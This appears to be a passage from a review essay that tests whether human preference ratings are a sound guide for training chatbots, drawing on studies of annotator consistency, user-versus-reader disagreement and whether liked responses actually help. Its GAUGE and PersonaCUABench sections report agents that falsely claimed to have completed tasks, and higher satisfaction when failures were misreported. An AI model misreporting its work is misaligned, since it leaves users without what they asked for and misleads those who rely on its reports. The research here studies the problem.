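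In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next.

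These cases show that such labels exist but not how common they are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The classification also relies on the researchers' view of what a person could plausibly care about. Because PRISM participants rated opening responses side by side, the same greeting might deserve different scores depending on which responses appeared with it.

PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, includes three pairs of prompts that make essentially the same request in different words. A person's two ratings of a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

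### Noise that cancels and noise that leans

Developers could reply that this is ordinary noise. If five annotators share a preference and each reports it correctly 80% of the time, the majority label is correct 94% of the time. Random clicks also largely cancel out over many labels, as a judge's random errors do.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of where people prefer to see advertisements in chatbot answers, supports this reply. The researchers repeatedly split their preference labels into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. The halves matched almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 in two versions of the task. However, two halves with the same bias would match just as well. High reliability therefore shows that the pooled result is not mostly chance, but it does not show that preference produced it.

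So a great deal depends on whether the noise leans in one direction. Some leanings are easy to remove. In PRISM-X, participants ranked the rightmost model first 28.6% of the time instead of 25%, but Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the positions, so no model gained from it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in harm ratings has a direction that pooling can't remove. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

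$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of equally many of their ratings drawn at random}}.$$

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators that decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts.

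The filter in this simulation removed half of the annotators. Removing a random half would also have changed some borderline verdicts, so inconsistency probably accounts for only part of the 18.6%.

A more serious problem is that the measure counts differences between prompts as inconsistency. Suppose one annotator gives 95 to a request for methods of self-injury and 10 to a question from someone who wants to know which household objects are dangerous in order to avoid them. That annotator would score as less consistent than one who gives both prompts 95. People can therefore look consistent by rating everything in a theme as equally harmful, which would link consistency to severity even if every annotator would give exactly the same ratings again. The lean in the ratings is real, but unstable opinions may not cause it.

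PluriHarms also contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, rather than choices between responses, so the 18.6% figure can't be carried over to helpfulness labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce better reward models.

### What people say they want and what they reward

If labels record preferences, they should have some connection to what annotators say they care about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looks for this connection in PRISM, using 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people. Before talking to any model, each person rated the importance of seven qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness and factuality had the highest average ratings (89.6 and 88.7), and reflecting the person's own values had the lowest (54.2).

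The survey had no question about length, but length had the strongest link to ratings. Chen and colleagues compared the scores a person gave to different responses to the same prompt, adjusting for the model, the position on the screen and other features of the text. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. The same increase was associated with 1.93 more points for lists and headings, and 2.14 fewer for refusals and disclaimers. Among the features chosen to match the surveyed qualities, similarity to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points and cautious wording with almost no difference.

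Participants may have preferred longer responses for their content rather than their length. PRISM instructed its models to keep responses under 50 words, so a longer response may often have had room for a fact that a shorter one left out. Participants did perceive longer responses as more factual and informative, but nobody independently checked whether they were.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether people who called a quality important also gave it more weight in their ratings. They measured each quality in three ways, and the answer depended on which they used. The last column gives the average extra rating points for one standard deviation more of a quality, when the person's stated importance for it is also one standard deviation higher:

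| Measure of a quality | Extra points |
|---|---|
| One text feature, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality | 0.00 |
| Twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict people's perceptions | 0.33 |
| Other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

People who said factuality mattered most to them favoured responses from models that other people found factual, but not responses with more numbers and names. The effect disappeared when each priority was matched with the wrong quality, so it wasn't only a general preference for good models. A gap between what people say they value and what they reward can therefore come from a poor measure of that quality, even when people understand their own preferences.

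One reason for caution is that an average over many people contains less random error than a feature of a single text. Perceptions of the seven qualities were also highly correlated across the 21 models (0.92 on average), so they are hard to separate. Even the largest effect was less than one point out of 100.

People's concrete comments predicted how much weight they later gave to length, but their relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

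Still, information about a person barely helped predict which response they would prefer. A model fitted to everyone's ratings correctly ordered 65.8% of unseen response pairs. The most useful personal information raised that figure by 0.13 percentage points, stated priorities gave no detectable gain, and demographic details made the predictions worse. A better statistical model of the pooled ratings, without personal information, added 1.11 points.

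People's tastes may still differ. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone one standard deviation below average in their liking for length gives it about a quarter of the usual weight, and someone one standard deviation above gives it nearly twice the usual weight. But the median participant had only six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. People may have stable preferences that can't be measured reliably from a handful of ratings.

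### The same people two years later

When Kirk and colleagues showed returning PRISM participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But agreeing with one's own words is easy, and such general statements may not predict which response a person will pick.

In the main experiment, which is more telling, Kirk and colleagues trained one copy of a small Llama model on everyone's 2023 ratings, and another that also learned from each participant's own ratings. Participants compared four models without knowing which was which: these two, the original, and one that had only a written description of the participant in its prompt. After one response from each, they chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the model trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the one with the description 17.7%.

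This is good evidence that premise 1 holds in the aggregate. If the labels from 2023 had been mostly random, training on them probably would not have produced models that the same people chose more often two years later, with new prompts. Most of the benefit came from preferences that participants shared. After full conversations, they scored the personalised model only 1.46 points out of 100 above the pooled one, and their rankings showed no clear difference between the two.

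The models had partly learned to write more. Their opening responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a response by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the personalised model still had a clear advantage over the original, but the advantage of the model trained on pooled ratings shrank further.

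## The person who asked and the outside reader

Premise 2 of the substitution argument is that an outside reader prefers the same response as the person who asked. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a quick pasta recipe and gets a good one for carbonara, which contains eggs and pork. She then writes that the recipe should be vegan. Was the first response unhelpful?

An annotator who saw only the first exchange would probably rate the recipe highly, because nothing in the request ruled out eggs, but the user can't use it. If she is vegan and forgot to say so, the recipe never suited her. If she learned after getting the recipe that a vegan friend is coming to dinner, it was helpful at first. Even an annotator who reads the whole conversation may not be able to tell which happened.

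The annotator and the user can both be right, because the annotator estimates how well the recipe suits people who type those words, while the user reports how well it suited her. Suppose one in twenty people who ask for a pasta recipe is vegan and doesn't mention it. A chatbot trained only on this user's complaint might start asking everyone about their diet, which would annoy many of the other nineteen. So the annotator's rating could be the better guide to answering strangers, even though it is wrong for this user.

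The user also knows things that an annotator has to guess, such as what the meal is for, whether she needs to be told how to boil pasta, and how much text she is willing to read while cooking. If she rates the response after dinner, she knows how the dish turned out.

When the user and the annotator disagree about a response, the annotator may be missing a fact, such as a guest being vegan, and would change her verdict if she learned it. Or the two may differ in taste. The annotator could know that the user likes detailed explanations and still dislike them herself. Random errors and differences in how harshly the two rate can also look like a difference in taste.

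### Early comparisons

Researchers compared users' ratings with those of outside readers before most people had used a chatbot based on a large language model. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, collected 1,131 conversations in which university students and staff put their own questions to a search assistant played by another person with access to search engines. Users rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4 after each conversation. Groups of three annotators then read and rated conversations, with instructions to put themselves in the user's position.

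The annotators' median rating matched the user's in only 33% of conversations. Much of the disagreement was between the top two grades, "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", and merging them raised the match rate to 62%. The annotators also did better at ranking. When a user rated two conversations differently, the annotators put them in the same order 71% or 77% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the three verdicts.

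Chu and colleagues then had the annotators revise their ratings and discuss the remaining disagreements. Fleiss's kappa among the annotators rose from −0.13 to 0.96, but their exact agreement with the users whose satisfaction they were estimating only rose from 33% to 35%. High agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence for premise 2, especially if they reached it by discussion.

In 33 conversations, the user's and the annotators' ratings differed by two grades or more, and the user gave the lower rating in 29 of them. The most common reason was length. Eight users found the replies too short to be useful, and three found them too long to dig through. Two users complained that the assistant was slow, which annotators can easily miss when they read a finished transcript. Eight users gave no reason.

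Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, made a similar comparison using four chatbots designed to be empathetic. Participants acted out assigned emotional situations with the chatbots and then rated the conversations. Crowd workers later rated the transcripts, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with the participants' ratings. When GPT-4 rated the transcripts using detailed instructions, its correlation with the participants' ratings was 0.58.

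That result suggests that missing information isn't the only reason outside readers go wrong. GPT-4 hadn't taken part in the conversations either, so the transcripts must have contained clues that the crowd workers missed or used inconsistently. The workers also barely agreed with each other, so random error probably explains much of the gap. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that can be read much like kappa, was between 0.05 and 0.11, even after the researchers had rejected a quarter of the submitted work.

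Averaging removed much of that error. The crowd workers' average scores for each chatbot had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' average scores. But the workers' ratings clearly distinguished only one of the four chatbots from the others, and they did not reproduce the way the participants' ratings depended on whether the situation was happy or upsetting.

Svikhnushina and Pu cite *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the HALIE framework, as one of several works arguing that first-party ratings are the most reasonable approximation of how people perceive a system. In Svikhnushina and Pu's own study, the first-party raters acted out a feeling the researchers had assigned them. Ratings from a person who is actually grieving might differ even more from those of someone reading the transcript.

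### When everyone reads the same page

If missing facts fully explained the disagreement, people given the same facts would agree. In *User Perceptions of Privacy and Helpfulness in LLM Responses to Privacy-Sensitive Scenarios*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) asked 94 people to judge GPT-5's responses to 90 scenarios involving private information, such as drafting an email from a message history. Each scenario had one response, which at least five participants rated for helpfulness and privacy. They also said whether they would use the response if they were the person in the scenario. None of the participants had made the request themselves, so the study compares outside readers with each other.

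Participants called the response helpful in 87% of their evaluations, but their agreement across all the questions was low (alpha 0.36). In a fifth of the scenarios, at least one participant was "extremely unlikely" to use the response and another was "extremely likely" to. In a scenario that called for an email to a colleague about team morale, one participant found the draft very helpful because it was informative but casual, while another found it very unhelpful because it left out the most important details about the business.

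This could be a difference in taste, but the two participants may also have imagined different purposes for the email. Asking annotators to put themselves in the user's position prompts them to make up the missing information, and each may make up something different.

Wu and colleagues gave the same survey to five language models, which agreed with each other (alpha 0.78) much more than the people did. But each model's helpfulness ratings correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34 with the participants' average. Three of the models reached 0.60 to 0.68 on the privacy questions, so the participants' averages weren't too noisy to predict. However, the privacy questions included how sensitive the information was, which probably varies more between scenarios than the helpfulness of GPT-5's answers. When nearly every response is rated highly, there is little variation for even a good judge to predict.

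Some of the models' errors involved stated needs. In one scenario, a student told her friends she was nervous about finding a job, and GPT-5 drafted a reply that mentioned the time of another friend's interview. As a judge, GPT-5 rated itself "extremely likely" to use this reply, on the grounds that it answered her question. Four of the five participants were unlikely to use it, and one pointed out that she had asked for job-hunting tips.

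### Predicting a user's satisfaction

Researchers can also give a model judge some of what the user knows and measure how much its predictions improve. Wang, Guo and colleagues did this in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (May 2026), using 6,474 chatbot responses that 90 Chinese users had rated from 1 to 5. The users were planning meals, gifts, trips or ways to learn a skill. Judges given no information about the user predicted these ratings poorly, with correlations of at most 0.21. A judge given a summary of that user's ratings and requirements in other kinds of task reached 0.36.

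Most of that gain may come from scoring habits. A much simpler method, which copied the score of the most similar turn in the user's history, reached 0.33. If one user mostly gives 5s and another mostly gives 3s, a method that distinguishes the two users will predict their ratings better, even if it can't predict which responses either of them prefers. The judge that reached 0.36 benefited directly from these habits, because the researchers adjusted its scores to follow the distribution of the user's past ratings.

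The summary was more useful for finding responses that had disappointed the user, meaning those rated 3 or lower. The F1 score for this task is high only if a judge finds most of these responses and raises few false alarms. The judge with the summary scored 0.37, compared with 0.24 for copying an old rating and at most 0.30 for judges without information about the user. This suggests that some of what users want carries over from one task to another, though 0.37 is low.

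A user's next actions may reveal more than their history. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) studied AI Overviews, the generated summaries that search engines show above their results. The researchers collected 6,589 searches from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who had rated the overview from 1 to 5 in a pop-up. For each search, the researchers also recorded how long the overview stayed on the user's screen, which results the user clicked and how the user reworded the search.

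On a test set of 1,318 searches, the researchers varied what the model DeepSeek-V3.2 could see when it predicted these ratings. They ran the same test on 554 searches from a laboratory study with 31 participants:

| What the judge could see | Search engine users | Laboratory participants |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Everything except the user's behaviour | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Everything except the text of the overview | 0.36 | 0.17 |

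The numbers are correlations with the users' ratings. For real search engine users, the judge did about as well when it couldn't see the overview's text as when it couldn't see what the user did next. In the laboratory, where participants worked on assigned tasks, the text mattered more.

Behaviour still needs interpretation. Someone who spends more than 30 seconds on a linked page may have found the overview inadequate, or the overview may have made them curious about something else. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a smaller model to interpret such behaviour. Their best result, on the search engine data, was a correlation of 0.46, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings ($0.46^2 \approx 0.21$). In 2022, Chu and colleagues had found a similarly modest gain from using behaviour. In 65% of cases, they could tell from annotators' ratings of individual replies which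 of two conversations had satisfied the user. Taking account of when users carried on or stopped raised this to 70%.

### Faults in users' own scores

Some of the variation that judges can't predict may be the user's fault. Users can rate responses carelessly, too kindly or not at all.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, compared people's scores with what they said in an interview. Crowd workers each chatted with one of six models, usually for 10 to 15 minutes, and then answered questions about the experience from an automated interviewer run by GPT-4o. In the 1,206 sessions that passed a quality check, participants gave the models an average of 4.58 out of 5. They were much less enthusiastic in the interviews, where some complained of wordy or generic answers. Another model classed their comments as bad (1), mediocre (2) or good (3),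 and the comments about their general impressions averaged 1.97.

Participants' scores correlated only weakly with what they said, and the two measures ranked the models differently. Llama 3.3 had the highest average score (4.71) but the second-lowest rating for general impressions (1.80), while DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest average score (4.38) but the second-highest rating (2.06).

The interviews aren't necessarily closer to the truth. The interviewer asked what could be improved, which invites complaints, and a model turned the answers into numbers. Those numbers correlated fairly well (0.77) with human ratings of general impressions. The participants may also have given unusually generous scores. They were paid workers who could join only if requesters had approved 99% of their previous work, so they had some reason to avoid seeming difficult. Still, when nearly everyone gives a 4 or a 5,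 the score can't distinguish delighted users from those who found the chatbot merely acceptable.

The few people who rate responses in real products may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, but only 1% of satisfied users press a thumb button, compared with 4% of dissatisfied ones. The developer receives eight thumbs up and eight thumbs down, so approval looks like 50% when it is 80%. Comparing two versions of a chatbot helps if the same kinds of people rate both, but it can mislead if the new version changes who responds, for example by annoying people enough that they decide to leave a rating. The search engine ratings have a similar weakness because they come only from people who chose to answer a pop-up.

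Users can also be satisfied for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In the search engine data, automated measures of how faithfully an overview reflected its sources correlated with users' satisfaction at only 0.08 or less. Measures of whether it addressed the question correlated more strongly, at 0.23 to 0.32. An outside reader who checks the sources might disagree with the user and be right, particularly if they are an expert.

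### How much is missing information?

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society from a dataset that lists what each asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Annotators rated both responses highly for general helpfulness, at about 4.9 and 4.4 out of 5. On the asker's own criteria, the two averaged about 4.9 and 1.5.

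Without any information about the asker, the best judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the intended response 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject. When it was given the asker's criteria, it picked the intended response 98–99% of the time. Missing information therefore accounts for almost all of its errors in this test.

But the test was built to produce that result, because Gemini wrote the responses to fit or avoid a list and then had to recognise which one fitted. The askers never compared the two responses, so we don't know whether they would have chosen the intended one. They might have preferred the other because it was funnier or raised something they hadn't thought of. The 98–99% shows that a judge can apply a person's criteria once it has them, but not how often real users and outside readers disagree because the reader lacks those criteria.

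Judges who knew nothing about the asker did much better than chance. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and ordinary good advice. In one example, the asker's criteria included communication with a supervisor, which many people would consider sensible advice anyway. The other response was also slightly less helpful in general. Writing style may have revealed a few answers, since a classifier that counted only words like "the" and "of" reached 61–65% accuracy. Style probably wasn't the main clue, though, because rewording every response changed the accuracy of the six reward models tested by no more than about two points.

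Finding out an asker's criteria is harder than applying them. When Ma and colleagues gave judges the asker's earlier posts, the judges generally became less accurate. They did better when a separate model first used the posts to infer what the asker might want from the answer, but their accuracy remained far below the 98–99%.

On the PRISM data, by contrast, personal information barely improved predictions of which response someone would prefer. These findings are consistent if information about the occasion is more useful than information about the person. The criteria in Personalized RewardBench apply to a particular question, while the PRISM participants described their priorities in general. Someone who knows that a user cares about factual accuracy and dislikes long answers still doesn't know that she is cooking for a vegan tonight.

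Taste is harder to isolate, partly because an annotator who learns that a user likes short answers can predict her choice without sharing the preference. A direct test would have users choose between responses and write down their purpose and constraints. One group of annotators would see these notes and another wouldn't. The difference in how often each group matched the users' choices would measure the effect of missing facts. The users would also repeat their choices a few days later. If they matched their own earlier choices 80% of the time and the informed annotators matched those choices 70% of the time, the 10-point gap would be a reasonable first estimate of the effect of taste. None of these studies included such a test, so it is still unknown how much of the disagreement comes from missing information and how much from taste.

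## Judging a response helpful and being helped by it

Premise 3 of the substitution argument is that a response people judge helpful does help. Testing this premise requires a task with a checkable outcome and people who both judge the responses and use them.

### Plans that people liked and plans that worked

Balepur and colleagues ran the most direct test, an experiment with step-by-step plans. Their website, Planorama, gave 126 people questions from a pool of 300, half of them maths problems and half trivia questions that required looking up several facts. For each question, one of four language models, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus, had written two plans that differed in strategy, detail or number of steps. Each plan listed what to work out and in what order, but did not include the answers.

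Before each question, most participants read both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or declared a tie. The website then gave them one of the two at random and showed it one step at a time. They had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for maths or a search engine for trivia. In total, they compared plans 5,584 times and tried to follow one 4,388 times.

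Random assignment matters here because strong problem-solvers might prefer terse plans. If people had used the plans they picked, terse plans could then have looked effective even if they helped nobody.

Nobody could try both plans for a question, because after the first attempt they would know the answer. Each plan's results therefore came from different people, and a plan could look good because able people happened to get it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that examiners use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the students who answered it. For person $j$ following plan $i$, the model sets

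$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big), \qquad \text{expected } \log(\text{time}) = \mu + \gamma_i(\beta_i - \theta_j).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the person's skill, $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of answering the question with that plan, $\gamma_i$ is how much skill matters, $\mu$ is a baseline, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The full model rescales $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately for accuracy and time, and uses times only from correct answers. If $\gamma$ is 1, a person with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of success with a plan of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance with a plan of difficulty 1. Since both plans are for the same question, the one with the lower $\beta$ counts as more helpful.

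The researchers then checked how often various signals picked the more helpful plan. A tie counted as half, so guessing would score 50%:

| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Most users' choice | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a model judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models (lowest to highest) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| A GPT-4o agent's own success with each plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |

No signal reached 63%. With 150 questions in each column, chance alone can easily move a figure by eight points either way. Over all 300 questions, users picked the more helpful plan 53.8% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. GPT-4o did so 57.5% of the time, which is probably a little better than guessing. That gap of under four points is too small to support Balepur and colleagues' suggestion that outsiders may be less biased judges than the people doing the task.

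The reward models were better at predicting what people liked. They matched users' choices on 53–67% of maths questions and 60–66% of trivia questions. They picked the plan that worked better for the GPT-4o agent only 35–43% of the time, so a developer using one of them to choose plans for the agent would have done better by choosing the plan it ranked lower.

Even if each person picked the plan that suited them, the majority's choice could be a poor guide, because some people might work better with a detailed plan and others with a short one. Plans were assigned at random, so the researchers could test this by comparing people who got the plan they had picked with people who got the other one. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate.

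### What people liked about the plans

Simple features of the text predicted people's choices better than they predicted benefit. Users preferred plans with fewer steps, and in trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. Five such features explained 12–14% of the variation in users' preferences and 37–58% of the variation in the models' preferences, but at most 5% of the variation in benefit.

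Shorter trivia plans did help people more, so brevity wasn't always misleading. People may have preferred short plans because they expected to carry out every step themselves, which could explain why people in the PRISM data preferred longer answers instead.

On 129 questions, most users preferred the less helpful plan. One asked about a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws (one point each) and 5 two-pointers per game, and wanted to know how many three-pointers she averaged. The more popular plan worked with totals for all the games:

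$$345 - (4 \times 15) - (5 \times 2 \times 15) = 135 \text{ points}, \qquad 135 \div 3 \div 15 = 3.$$

The other plan worked out a single game:

$$345 \div 15 = 23, \qquad 23 - 4 - 10 = 9 \text{ points}, \qquad 9 \div 3 = 3.$$

Both plans give the right answer, but only 30% of the people who used the popular plan got it on their first try, while everyone who used the other plan did. The popular plan involves larger numbers and makes it easy to confuse points with shots. Even the paper's summary of that plan gives 45 points where there should be 135, apparently because the player made 45 three-pointers.

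Other problems appeared only in use and could not have been found by reading the text. For a question about which country the Auckland Aces' sport comes from, people preferred a plan that used a single search. When someone tried it, the search engine returned an irrelevant page, while a plan with two smaller searches worked every time.

Checking the plans for errors wouldn't have solved the problem either. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans and found that in most of them, someone had carried out a correct step badly. One plan told people to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price of a bracelet, and a participant counted six letters instead of seven.

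### How much noise could hide

The strongest reason to doubt the low scores in the table is that only about seven people tried each plan. Suppose 80% of people answer correctly with one plan and 60% with another. With seven people on each, the better plan comes out ahead only about 79% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Completion times add some information, but many pairs of plans probably differed by less than 20 percentage points.

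Mistakes in the benefit labels lower every agreement figure. Suppose these mistakes are unrelated to those of users and GPT-4o. If the labels are right on 80% of questions, users' 53.8% agreement implies that they picked the truly better plan about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o's 57.5% implies about 63%. If the labels are right on only 65% of questions, the true rates are about 63% for users and 75% for GPT-4o. Users may therefore be better at spotting helpful plans than the table suggests, and GPT-4o may be quite good at it.

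Comparing people who got the plan they preferred with people who got the other one avoids this problem, because the comparison averages over many attempts and doesn't need a label for each plan. But it could miss good judgement if the two plans for most questions were about equally good, since getting the preferred one would then make little difference.

Balepur and colleagues report that the better plan in each pair led to clearly better results than the worse one, but they sorted the plans by those same results, which would produce a gap even between identical plans. The GPT-4o agent's success correctly predicted which trivia plans helped people in 62.7% of cases, well above chance, which is better evidence of real differences. Some plans probably did differ in ways that matter to whoever follows them, but it isn't clear how many.

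The experiment therefore shows that people gained little or nothing measurable from getting the plan they preferred. It doesn't show whether this was because they judged the plans badly or because the plans differed little in how much they helped.

The tasks were also narrow. Each had one right answer and a three-minute limit, and by design the plans left out answers that a chatbot would normally give. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be better judges. The models' age affects the result for human judgement less directly, although people may find newer models' plans easier or harder to judge.

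### Learning words and writing code

Two older studies measured benefit in more practical settings. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), Balepur and another team studied 45 students as they learned difficult English words with a flashcard app for three months. A language model had written two memory aids for each word, such as linking "benevolent" to "benefit" because a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. Students who got a word wrong saw one of the two aids and rated it from 1 to 5. Students who got it right chose which of the two would help them learn better. The app also counted how many turns each student needed to type the correct definition.

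Leaving out ties, the aid with the higher average rating helped students learn faster than the other aid did in 50.7% of 73 pairs. The aid most students chose did so in 40.7% of 59 pairs. With so few pairs, the second figure is consistent with guessing and doesn't establish that students tended to pick the worse aid. The labels were also noisy, averaging fewer than four per pair.

Students' ratings of an aid were almost unrelated to how many turns they then needed. The correlation was −0.06, whereas accurate ratings would have produced a strongly negative one. However, hard words take more turns with any aid, which could hide a modest relationship.

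These students were learning the words for themselves, so the result doesn't depend on an outsider guessing what they needed. However, it measures only short-term recall. Balepur and colleagues kept students' ratings in their training data partly because an offensive memory aid might work well, and a task score doesn't capture that kind of harm.

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, studied programming. They gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as possible. Participants had either no assistance or help from one of seven models, which suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. For the three kinds of model that the researchers tested in both forms, the results were:

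| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time per task, compared with no assistance | +10 seconds | −64 seconds | −78 seconds |
| Typed suggestions that users accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat responses that users copied code from | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness rating out of 10 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

GPT-3.5 did best of the three models on every measure, but the order of the other two depended on whether they were ranked by preference or by benefit. People finished tasks faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it as less helpful. Many complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the rest of their code, and its chat version took about ten seconds to respond, twice as long as the others.

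This isn't strong evidence that preferences and productivity are unrelated. Each group had only about 25 to 39 people, and the difference in acceptance rates between the two CodeLlama models could easily be due to chance. None of the models significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

Whether programmers kept a suggestion was a better sign of its usefulness than whether they accepted it. Code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 was more likely to remain in the program over the next minute than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the differences in speed. Accepting a suggestion takes one key press, and programmers often do it just to see the code properly formatted.

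Expectations can also affect ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people did tasks such as generating images and writing outreach messages, using models that differed in capability and in how they were presented. Their evaluations reflected what they expected more than how well the model performed.

### When the failure is out of sight

People had a chance to notice when a plan or a piece of code failed, but a customer who asks an airline's chatbot to change a booking may be told that it has done so and leave happy, even if the booking is unchanged. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, measured how well satisfaction tracks success in such conversations. Language models played customers with assigned personalities, and other models served them as retail or airline agents. Each task had a required result, such as a particular change to an order,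 which software could check almost entirely without a model.

Three paid annotators with no special expertise then read 150 of the conversations and rated them from 1 to 7. They saw only what the customer and agent had written, not what the agent did in the company's database. Their instructions were to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics".

The panel rated 40 conversations as satisfactory, with a score of 5 or more, but the agent had failed the task in 23 of them (57.5%). The failure rate was almost the same across all 150 conversations (57.3%), which included some with agents the researchers had deliberately hampered. A satisfactory rating therefore gave no indication of whether the agent had succeeded. The annotators' separate ratings of how helpful the agent seemed were no better at indicating success, with which they had a correlation of −0.13.

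In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all of his pending T-shirt orders to a particular colour, size and style. The agent reported that it had made the changes, and the panel gave the conversation an average of 5.5. But the agent had left one order unchanged, and a real customer might have found out only when the wrong shirt arrived.

The three annotators agreed closely with each other (alpha 0.79), and two model judges reproduced their satisfaction scores well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. Premise 4 therefore held, but the annotators' scores had no relation to success.

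The researchers asked the annotators about feelings and hid the evidence of success, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of human judgement. The customers were also simulated, so nobody in the study was helped or left without help. The result still matters to developers who check a model judge only against satisfaction ratings from people who read transcripts.

Bodhwani and colleagues got much better results from a model judge that had the customer's goal and a record of the agent's actions, and was told to give priority to whether the agent followed company policy and completed the task. Across a larger set of conversations with 25 agents, the agents failed 40.2% of tasks overall, but only 20.0% of tasks in the conversations this judge approved. A judge that saw only the dialogue and imitated a customer's feelings did no better than chance at telling successes from failures.

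The researchers also used human ratings of maths tutoring conversations from *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of whether simulated users can stand in for real ones. Of the 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 (38.7%) ended with a wrong answer. One received 10 out of 10 even though the tutor said that 11 players who each pass to every other player three times make 165 passes. The correct answer is 330, because each player makes 30 passes. The 38.7% alone doesn't show whether the ratings were informative, because that depends on how often lower-rated conversations ended with a wrong answer.

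### Where satisfaction follows success

Other studies have found a much closer connection. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) measured the share of a task's steps that voice assistants completed when they had to use outside tools. This share correlated at 0.87 with users' overall satisfaction. There were exceptions. For example, a system based on GPT-4o-mini completed 64.1% of steps but received lower ratings than one based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that completed 61.2%. Differences in speed or naturalness could outweigh a gap this small.

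*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through recipes and home repairs. Users who finished their task gave it an average rating of 4.17, while those who never started one gave it 3.05. Some of this gap may exist because people who like an assistant are more likely to keep using it until they finish.

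These results don't necessarily conflict with GAUGE, partly because satisfaction, like a model judge, is more reliable for ranking whole systems than for single conversations. In GAUGE, the judge that only imitated a customer's feelings put two agents in the wrong order 10% of the time when their success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, and 30% of the time when the rates were closer. The better-informed judge was wrong 1% and 31% of the time, respectively. Competent agents also tend to be more pleasant to deal with, which makes a much better one easy to pick out.

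Another reason is that people can often see whether they succeeded. Someone cooking from a recipe can see whether they have made a meal, while the T-shirt customer knows only what the agent reported. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for users with different personalities, found that some users were dissatisfied even though the agent had completed the task. It also found that, among certain failed tasks, satisfaction was higher when the agent misreported what it had done.

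### Rating a response after seeing the outcome

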